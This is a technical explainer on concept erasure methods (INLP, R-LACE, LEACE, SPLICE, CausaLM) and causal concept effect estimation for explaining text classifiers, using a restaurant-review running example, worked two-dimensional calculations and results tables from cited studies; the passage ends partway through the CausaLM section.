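# Concept erasure and causal-effect estimation for explaining neural text classifiers

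## What it means for a concept to affect a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or ratings from one to five stars. Most classifiers built since the late 2010s are neural networks, and people cannot tell why a network made a prediction by reading its millions of internal numbers. Concept-based explanation tries to give reasons in everyday terms, such as how much a review's remarks about the service affected the predicted rating, or how much a person's gender affected the occupation that a classifier assigned to their biography. Two families of methods try to measure such effects. Concept erasure removes a concept from the network's internal encoding of the text and checks whether the prediction changes. Causal-effect estimation treats the concept like a drug in a medical trial, and estimates how different the prediction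 would have been if the concept had been absent or had a different value.

The classifier under study is called the explained model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) splits it into two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder *h* turns a text *x* into a representation, a vector of numbers *h(x)*. Most of the early experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model from Google whose vectors have several hundred entries. The head *c* turns the vector into a prediction, so the full model is *f(x) = c(h(x))*. For star ratings, the head outputs five probabilities that sum to one.

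*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its dataset of restaurant reviews that people edited one aspect at a time with the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The review is positive about food and ambiance, is negative about service and doesn't mention noise. Its overall rating is four stars. What does the service concept contribute to the rating that a classifier predicts for this review?

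### Encoding and use

The representation *h(x)* can encode service without the head using it. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from *h(x)*. If it can tell praise of the service from complaints in new reviews, the representation encodes service. But suppose the head scores a class by a weighted sum *w·h*, and the probe predicts service from another weighted sum *v·h*. Even if the probe is perfect, *w* and *v* can be at right angles, in which case moving the representation along *v* does not change the class score.

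*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that a probe can recover a concept that a network did not need for its task. The study trained recurrent networks, an older type than BERT's, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help separate the answers. A probe still recovered tense from one encoder's representations 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, and 50% by chance. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for that type of encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

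Elazar and colleagues tested whether removing a decodable property from BERT makes it worse at its original task of predicting words. A linear probe found the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy (always guessing the more common answer gives 59.3%), yet erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe found with 89.5% accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy to 12.3%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage, though six is a small sample. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two more precise methods and found that deleting random directions did more harm than iterative nullspace projection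 in two of three cases. This casts more doubt on the large drops than on the phrase-boundary result, where erasure did no harm.

If removing a concept has no effect, that result holds for the point of removal but perhaps not for the network as a whole. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the point of removal. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result in very small networks that learn to close nested brackets. On the harder tasks, nesting depth was decodable (a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth), but deleting the directions that encode it did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions showed that these same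 directions did help to compute where the network attends.

Larger models show the gap too. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a language model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

### Why comparing reviews misleads

Another approach runs the classifier, without altering its internals, on reviews that praise the service and reviews that complain about it, then subtracts one group's average prediction from the other's.

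Well-run restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, so reviews that praise the service also contain more praise of the food. A classifier that ignored service entirely would still predict higher ratings for those reviews, and the subtraction would count the effect of food as an effect of service. Collecting more reviews does not help, because the correlation exists among the restaurants themselves.

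Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used images to create a case where an explanation method rates a concept as important even though it doesn't affect the classifier. Each image showed one red or green bar, and a network was trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network's answers still did not depend on colour, as recolouring a bar left them unchanged. Yet TCAV, a widely used explanation method that relies on correlation, gave colour an importance of 1.0, compared with zero on balanced data.

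Mistaking correlation for causation can lead people to wrongly accuse a text classifier of bias. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) imagine a sentiment classifier for political commentary. Writers use harsh adjectives for politicians they dislike, so a politician's name and a negative prediction often occur together. A correlational tool would then make the classifier look politically biased, even though it may be reacting only to the adjectives.

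### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Identifying the right comparison requires an account of how texts are produced. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A influences B. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives one for restaurant reviews. The unobserved state of the world, such as how the restaurant is run and how the evening went, influences food, service, ambiance and noise. These four concepts influence the text and the reviewer's star rating. Style and length, which have other causes, also influence the text. The explained model receives only the text and outputs a prediction.

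Goyal and colleagues point out that this last arrow, from text to prediction, is unlike the others. A concept can affect the prediction only through the text, and anyone who has the classifier can run that step as often as they like. All the uncertainty about causes is therefore in how concepts produce texts and how concepts depend on each other.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the concept under study and something else that affects the prediction. For example, good management improves the service and, separately, the food. Nobody observes management directly, but holding food fixed keeps management from distorting the comparison, so researchers often call food itself the confounding concept. A mediator is a variable through which the concept exerts part of its effect. If slow waiters let the lobster go cold, then food mediates part of the effect of service. Either arrangement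 can produce the same correlation between food and service, and researchers cannot tell from the reviews alone which one did, so the arrangement they draw in the graph is an assumption.

The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, distinguishes observing a value from imposing it. The expression E[*f(X)* | *S* = good] is the average prediction over reviews in which the service happened to be good, so it also reflects things that tend to accompany good service, such as better lobster. The expression E[*f(X)* | *do*(*S* = good)] is the average prediction if someone intervened to make the service good at every restaurant, regardless of who manages it. The intervention removes the causal arrows that lead into service and keeps those that lead out of it.

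### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues used this operator to define the causal concept effect, CaCE. For a change of concept *C* from value *c* to value *c′* it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$$

A concept's effect on a text classifier is the average treatment effect used in medical statistics, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. This definition assumes that one concept can be set without changing the others. The assumption fails when two concepts are mutually exclusive.

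CaCE describes a classifier's behaviour in general. For the lobster review one wants the individual causal concept effect, ICaCE, which Abraham and colleagues made the core of their benchmark. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_\varepsilon, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c'),\ \mathcal{E}=\varepsilon] - f(x_\varepsilon)$$

Here *ε* stands for everything about that dinner and that writer that the graph's concepts don't cover. The counterfactual text is the text that results from keeping *ε* fixed, setting the concept to its new value, and following the effects of that change along the graph's arrows. For the running example, it would be something like "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." The formula still includes an expectation because the same diner could have praised the waiter in several ways.

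Suppose the classifier gives the original review probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20 for one to five stars, and gives the version with the friendly waiter 0.01, 0.03, 0.11, 0.35 and 0.50. The ICaCE is the second set minus the first: −0.04, −0.07, −0.14, −0.05 and +0.30. Different ways of reducing this vector to one number give different results. The expected rating rises from 3.6 to 4.3, an effect of 0.7 stars. If only the most probable rating counts, as in the averages that Abraham and colleagues report, the effect is one star. Feder and colleagues sum the absolute differences in their definition of CaCE, which would give 0.6 here and lose the direction of the change.

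### Which texts, and which paths

An average effect depends on which texts are averaged. Toker and colleagues average over all texts, whatever their own value of the concept, comparing a version of each text at *c′* with a version at *c*. An alternative is to average only over texts that have the feature, such as reviews that complain about service, and ask how their predictions would change without it. Suppose that complaints about service mostly come with complaints about food, and that the classifier gives any review with terrible food one star regardless of the service. Better service would then change the predictions for reviews that complain about it very little, while the average effect over all reviews could still be large. Both averages are valid, but someone who wants to know whether complaints about waiters lower the predictions for the reviews that contain them needs the average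 over those reviews.

When one concept affects a prediction partly through another, called a mediator, an analyst must also choose between the total and the direct effect. Gat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's message to a doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. The total effect of a milder cough on the diagnosis therefore includes the effect of any change in the throat, so the counterfactual message may also describe a better throat. The direct effect holds the throat at its original state and changes only the words about the cough. Loss of taste stays fixed in both cases because the disease causes it, not the cough. An auditor of a hiring classifier would face the same choice over a career break that follows from a person's gender. The total effect is the right quantity if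 the break counts as part of the effect of gender. In the restaurant graph, no arrow runs from one concept to another, so the total and direct effects are the same.

### The label, the prediction and the deleted concept

Human ratings measure how much service matters to diners, which may differ from how much it matters to the classifier. What the classifier would predict if a review didn't mention service may also differ from what it would predict if the review had the opposite opinion of service. Abraham and colleagues measured all of these. The figures below are average changes in stars when only the service content of a review changes, for the human ratings and for a BERT classifier.

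| Change in what the review conveys about service | Human rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to praise | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Complaint to silence | +0.91 | +0.89 |
| Praise to silence | −0.53 | −0.45 |

When a complaint turns into praise, BERT's prediction changes almost 50% more than the human raters' scores. The comparison is rough because the human column pools the whole dataset and the classifier's column may not. Still, an explanation method that returned +0.98 for this classifier would have given the effect on the human raters instead of the effect on BERT. A concept can also affect the prediction less than the label. Toker and colleagues generated CV-screening data in which they could compare the effect of a candidate's race on the label with its effect on the prediction, and large commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o barely reacted to demographic concepts.

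The rows of the table also do not add up. For any single dinner, the effect of going from complaint to praise must equal the effect of going from complaint to silence plus the effect of going from silence to praise. The human figures for those two steps sum to 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44, well above the 0.98 reported for the direct change. This is possible only because the rows average over different sets of reviews. Each row uses the pairs of edited reviews that the dataset happens to contain for that change.

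Deletion has its own row because many methods can measure only its effect. In the toy example, replacing the excellent lobster with a terrible one lowers the rating from four stars to two, while leaving the lobster out lowers it to three. (For the waiter, both changes give five stars, the top of the scale.) Feder and colleagues distinguish the effect of changing a concept's value, which is CaCE, from the effect of its presence, which their own method targets. Abraham and colleagues note that both this method and iterative nullspace projection can estimate only the move to "unknown". On the BERT figures, using such an estimate for the effect of turning a rude waiter into a friendly one would give 0.89 instead of the correct 1.42.

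### Where the methods intervene

The concepts in a dinner shape the text of the review, the encoder *h* turns the text into a representation, and the head *c* turns the representation into class probabilities. Erasure changes the representation and leaves the text alone. It computes *c(r(h(x)))* − *c(h(x))*, where *r* removes the service information from the vector. Some versions retrain the encoder instead, which Feder and colleagues chose to do because in 2021 they considered realistic counterfactual texts too hard to generate. A related method replaces the old value with another one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the information, while a swap tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. All of these operations need access to the network's internals, and they may give the head a vector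 that no real review would produce.

Effect estimation works at an earlier stage, with the reviews themselves. It compares *f*'s output on the original review with its output on a rewritten version or a similar real review, or it adjusts statistically for food and ambiance across many reviews. These methods need no access to the classifier's internals, so they work on a model that can be reached only over the internet. However, they depend on a defensible view of which other things should stay fixed when the waiter's manners change.

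## Removing a concept by linear projection

An erasure function *r* should make a concept *Z* unpredictable from a representation and leave everything else in the representation unchanged. A popular way to make this problem tractable is to require both the eraser and the probes that try to recover *Z* to be linear. The eraser has the form *r(x) = Px + b*, where *x* now stands for the representation itself, *P* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a constant. The representation has linear guardedness if no linear predictor of *Z* does better than a constant guess.

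### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, starts by training a linear probe. The probe scores a review by a weighted sum *w·x* and predicts praise of the service if the score is high enough. Its null space is the set of vectors that score zero, which contains every direction at right angles to *w*. INLP projects each representation onto that space:

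$$x \mapsto x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The probe now gives every review the same score. A new probe may still predict the concept from another direction, so INLP trains a second probe on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common value. Each probe's direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so for a two-valued concept every round removes one more dimension.

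The first tests used GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. A linear probe could tell words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learning the directions from data lowered accuracy much more than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%.

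INLP can also remove much more than it needs to. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds to erase gender from BERT representations of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For the word vectors, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one well-chosen projection hid the concept about as well as INLP's 35 rounds and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. Their method, mean projection, removes the direction joining the average vectors of the two groups.

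A small example shows how INLP can go wrong. Suppose a representation has only two entries. Half of the reviews praise the service (*Z* = +1) and half complain about it (*Z* = −1). The entries have mean 0, and their covariances with each other and with *Z* are

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XZ}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average vector is then (1, 0) for praise and (−1, 0) for complaints, so the groups' averages differ only in the first entry. The best least-squares probe still uses both entries, with weights proportional to (2, −1). The second entry is correlated with the part of the first that is unrelated to service, so subtracting half the second entry from the first cancels some of that noise.

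INLP first removes the probe's direction, (2, −1), which leaves all the reviews on a line along (1, 2). The two groups still have different averages on that line, so a second probe detects the concept again, and the second projection maps every review to (0, 0). This removes all other information along with service, whereas mean projection would have deleted only the first entry.

### Erasure as a game

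Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, traced the problem to the way INLP picks directions. INLP finds the direction that the current best probe uses, which is generally not the direction whose removal does most harm to every possible probe. They recast erasure as a game between a probe *θ*, which tries to minimise its prediction error, and a projection *P*, which tries to maximise that error:

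$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(z_n,\ g^{-1}(\theta^{\top} P x_n)\big)$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss for a wrong prediction, *g*⁻¹ turns the probe's score into a prediction (a probability, for a two-valued concept), and 𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove *k* dimensions. The researcher picks the smallest *k* that removes the concept.

For a least-squares probe, the game's exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between the representation and the concept. In the two-entry example that direction is (1, 0), so a single projection, (*x*₁, *x*₂) → (0, *x*₂), is enough. For a logistic regression probe, no formula for the solution is known, and the set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE, the practical version of the method, therefore searches a larger set that includes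 all such averages. It alternates between improving the probe slightly and changing *P* slightly to make the probe perform worse, and it moves *P* back into the larger set after each round.

The comparison below uses BERT representations of biographies. After each erasure, the researchers retrained a linear head to predict the profession. The gap is the typical difference, across professions, between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier predicts correctly. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

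| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one dimension with R-LACE was enough to hide gender from linear probes. INLP removed 99 more, which lowered profession accuracy by seven points. Hiding gender from a probe does not show that the classifier relied on the removed dimension. In a version of BERT that Ravfogel and colleagues first trained on the profession task, R-LACE cut the gender probe's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gender gap in profession predictions fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, less than its variation between training runs.

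### When a representation is linearly guarded

R-LACE needs a numerical search, and its guarantee is only as good as the point where the search stops. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, removed the need for a search by proving that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The representation is linearly guarded against the concept.
2. The average representation is the same for every value of the concept.
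3. Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

Equal averages imply guardedness for any convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss used to train classifiers. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each of a linear predictor's predictions with the average prediction for its group cannot increase the loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average equals its prediction for the group's average vector. If all groups share one average vector, the replaced predictions are all the same, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction.

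For the reverse, start from the best constant predictor under the log loss. If the group averages differ, a small weight on the direction in which they differ lowers the loss, and the representation was not guarded after all. The link with covariance is an identity. For an entry *Xᵢ* and an indicator *Zⱼ* that equals 1 when the concept has value *j*,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

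which is zero exactly when the group average equals the overall average.

An eraser *r(x) = Px + b* changes the covariance with the concept from Σ_XZ to *P*Σ_XZ. It therefore guards the concept if and only if *P* sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Erasing a concept with *k* values requires removing at most *k* − 1 dimensions. The condition determines which directions *P* must delete but not where *P* sends other directions, so many erasers satisfy it.

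### The LEACE map

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the guarding eraser with the smallest average squared change, E‖*r(X)* − *X*‖². It has a closed form:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$$

The matrix *W* whitens the representation, rescaling and rotating it so that its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The superscript + marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when some directions have no variance. LEACE centres and whitens the representation, isolates the part in the directions correlated with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original.

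With a two-valued concept and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - t(x)\,\Sigma_{XZ}, \qquad t(x) = \frac{\Sigma_{XZ}^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{\Sigma_{XZ}^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XZ}}$$

The number *t(x)* is the score of the best least-squares probe, up to scale. In the example, Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ is (2/3, −1/3) and the denominator is 2/3, so *t(x)* = *x*₁ − *x*₂/2. Subtracting that amount from the first entry gives

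$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_2/2,\ x_2)$$

The orthogonal projection sets the first entry to zero, while LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second entry. This replacement adds no linear information about service because the second entry is uncorrelated with service. The mean squared change is E[(*x*₁ − *x*₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for LEACE and E[*x*₁²] = 2 for the orthogonal projection.

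LEACE would still be optimal if the measure of change gave some entries, or some combinations of entries, more weight than others. Each output entry is a separate least-squares problem, and weighting a problem does not change its solution. However, LEACE minimizes the average change across texts, so another projection can change an individual text less. For example, LEACE moves the vector (−1, 2) to (1, 2), a distance of 2, while the orthogonal projection moves it by only 1.

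### The effect depends on the eraser

A head added to this example predicts a favourable overall rating with a logit (the log-odds) of *x*₁ + *x*₂. A review that praises the service has the representation (2, 1), so its logit is 3, a probability of 0.953. The final row of the table uses a variant that Belrose and colleagues derived for cases where the editor knows each text's concept label. It subtracts only the part of the vector that the label predicts.

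| Eraser | (*x*₁, *x*₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Probability for (2, 1) | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.500 | −0.453 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, *x*₂) | 2 | 0.731 | −0.222 |
| LEACE | (*x*₂/2, *x*₂) | 1.5 | 0.818 | −0.135 |
| LEACE with known labels | (*x*₁ − *Z*, *x*₂) | 1 | 0.881 | −0.072 |

All four erasers give perfect linear guardedness, but the "effect of service" on this one prediction varies among them by a factor of six. It is reasonable to prefer a smaller edit, because moving the vectors less is less likely to damage other information. However, there is no proof that the smallest edit produces the representation the review would have had without its remarks about service.

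At the last layer, the four erasers agree when their estimated effects are averaged over a group of reviews. Guardedness requires all groups to have the same average vector, so a linear head gives them the same average logit. All four erasers also preserve the overall mean, so erasing service raises the average logit of the complaining reviews to the overall average. The estimated effect is therefore just the original difference between those two averages.

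That difference is confounded in the same way as the earlier comparison. If good food and good service go together, a head that uses only the food content appears to respond to service. Fitting the eraser on reviews in which food and service are unrelated would avoid this. The calculation is exact only when the concept is erased at the last layer and the effect is measured in logits, because erasing at earlier layers or measuring probabilities introduces nonlinear steps.

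### One layer or every layer

Researchers can also erase a concept at an earlier layer, run the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and record how the output changes. Repeating this at each layer shows where removal affects the output most. But later layers may recover the concept from information that the linear eraser left behind or from other words in the text.

Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced with LEACE, erases the concept at every layer. The erasers have to be fitted in order because each edit changes what later layers receive. The procedure fits LEACE to the first layer's vectors, edits them, passes them to the second layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues through the last layer. INLP is unsuitable because it would remove dozens or hundreds of dimensions at each layer, which reduces a language model's output to gibberish.

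LEACE can lengthen vectors, as when (0, 2) becomes (1, 2) in the example. In early experiments, the vectors at some layers grew until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. The blend still guards the concept because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

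### Gender and parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE by removing gender from BERT's representations of biographies. It reduced a logistic regression probe for gender to chance accuracy and ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women dropped from 0.867 to 0.392.

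Refitting the head on the erased vectors raised profession accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. A refitted head is a different classifier and can use whatever gender information remains, so someone who wants to explain an existing classifier should keep its original head.

The second experiment erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time and measured how well BERT could still predict words. It used 18 coarse tags, such as noun and verb, from a corpus of English sentences. LEACE removed 17 of the model's 768 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and even then a probe could predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

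The two methods also gave different results for where in the network part of speech matters. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP deleted almost half of the space, so its result is hard to attribute to part of speech, and a researcher who had used INLP alone would have identified the wrong part of the network.

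In the third experiment, the researchers scrubbed part of speech from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words), tagged by software, and evaluated the models on another four million. As controls, they deleted random subspaces of the same size. They also scrubbed with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which removes the same directions as LEACE but by orthogonal projection. The figures are prediction losses in bits per byte, so lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each token is.

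| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. The first conclusion seems best supported for LLaMA. Three of the four Pythia models, including the largest, did worse after LEACE scrubbing than a predictor that ignores context. Losing grammatical categories should not make a model worse than such a predictor, so part of the damage probably comes from pushing the networks into states that never occurred in training. The researchers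 call for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech.

### What linear guardedness does not guarantee

Nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept that linear ones cannot. After INLP had reduced linear probes on the GloVe vectors to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear probe's failure is little evidence that the concept is gone. After R-LACE, both nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy. Erasing a concept in the middle of a network therefore leaves information that the later, nonlinear layers may be able to use.

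*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that even a linear head can leak the concept if it chooses between more than two classes. For example, suppose a set of reviews forms four equal clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Reviews in the upper-right and lower-left clusters praise the service, and those in the other two complain about it. Both groups have their average at the centre, so the representation is linearly guarded. But a linear classifier with four classes can assign each quadrant its own class, and the predicted class then reveals whether a review is praise or complaint. This is possible because choosing the highest class score is not a linear operation, even though the scores are linear in the representation.

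In one experiment, researchers used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT representations of biographies, then trained linear classifiers to reveal gender through their predicted class. Classifiers with four to eight classes could reveal almost all the information about gender. Because they were trained for that purpose, this shows what a classification head could do, not what an ordinary profession classifier does. When the researchers trained classifiers to choose between two professions, the predictions revealed little about gender. Still, a head that predicts one to five stars has enough classes for the problem to arise.

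When guardedness is defined by accuracy, it limits how differently a two-class linear head can treat the two concept groups. If both concept values are equally common and no linear classifier can predict the concept with accuracy more than *ε* above chance, the head predicts the positive class for the two groups at rates that differ by at most 2*ε*. LEACE does not guarantee this, because its theorem concerns convex losses. For example, a linear score might always be 0 for complaints, while for praise it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so the score is useless for reducing log loss. But a cut-off at 0.5 sorts 95% of the reviews correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another.

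Guardedness is also defined over a whole population, so it may not hold within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in their work on INLP that gender could be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses. They therefore trained each INLP probe for their classifiers on members of a single, randomly chosen class. The guarantee also no longer holds if the encoder keeps training after the eraser has been fitted. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), a study of a communication system, refits LEACE every five epochs because the encoder can otherwise move the private information into directions that the old eraser does not remove.

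### Erasers that protect other information

LEACE keeps the change small without regard to which information the change destroys. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint. Their eraser, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), must delete the covariance with the concept and exactly preserve the covariance with a task label *Y*:

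$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

SPLICE uses the matrix with the smallest mean squared change among those that satisfy both conditions. Suppose the task label in the two-entry example has equal covariance with both entries. SPLICE must then map (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂, *x*₂). The mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE, and the probability for the review at (2, 1) falls only to 0.881.

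Holstege and colleagues prove that all erasers that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if someone then refits a linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the example, LEACE, SPLICE and orthogonal projection all leave a vector that contains only *x*₂, which a new head can rescale as needed. When the head is frozen, as in explanation, the erasers generally produce different results.

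They tested the frozen case on Llama language models with prompts about professions. They wanted the models to stop using stereotypes, as with "plumber", when choosing between "he" and "she", but to keep using factual gender, as with "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. The factor for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14 under LEACE but rose to 24.27 under SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 under LEACE and to 13.43 under SPLICE. SPLICE preserved more factual gender than LEACE in all three models tested, but preserving a covariance did not keep the models' behaviour fixed.

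Protecting one direction while erasing another can also distort the representations. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates that a linear map can delete one direction and keep another exactly if the two are not parallel, but that it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At *ρ* = 0.9 the factor is 2.3, and at 0.99 it is 7.1. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network, and this stretching may be one reason. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proposes a more general eraser that represents several concepts and task features together and optimises the relations between them. R-LACE's objective is a special case of this method.

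SPLICE is a doubtful choice for explaining a rating classifier if the label it protects is the rating. Service influences the rating, so part of the covariance with the rating that SPLICE preserves comes from service. SPLICE also cannot solve the problem of correlated food and service, because any eraser that achieves linear guardedness makes the two groups' average logits equal.

Imposing guardedness separately within groups of texts is more promising. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* does this within each value of the task label, and the communication study fits a separate LEACE map for each label value. Restaurant reviews would naturally be grouped by their opinion of the food. Within such a group, differences in food no longer accompany differences in service, so erasing service does not require deleting the food information. Fitting the eraser would require enough reviews that praise the food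 but complain about the service.

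## Removing a concept by retraining, by nonlinear maps or by switching off learned features

Linear erasers edit the vectors that a trained encoder produces. When reviews that praise the food also tend to praise the service, erasing the service information also deletes some of the food information. CausaLM (Feder et al.) instead changes the encoder by training BERT further, with one task that makes it lose the concept under study and another that makes it keep a chosen confounder.

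### How CausaLM works

Before anyone builds a classifier on it, BERT has learned to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM continues this training on a copy of the encoder, with two extra heads attached. One head predicts the treated concept, whose effect the researcher wants to know. The other predicts the control concept, which is the suspected confounder. For the lobster review, these might be service and food. The encoder's parameters minimise

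$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sentences}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{treated}}$$

where each term is the prediction error on one task and *λ* sets the strength of the forgetting. The minus sign means that the encoder's loss falls when the service head makes more errors, while the service head's own parameters still change to make fewer. Feder and colleagues implement this with gradient reversal. In ordinary training, a correction passes backwards from a head into the encoder. Gradient reversal multiplies that correction by −*λ* on the way, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes service harder to predict.

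The researcher then trains a new rating classifier on the altered encoder, using the same labelled reviews as for the original. Both classifiers rate every test review, and the estimated effect is the average difference between their outputs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TReATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l}\left|\,p_l(x_i) - p'_l(x_i)\,\right|$$

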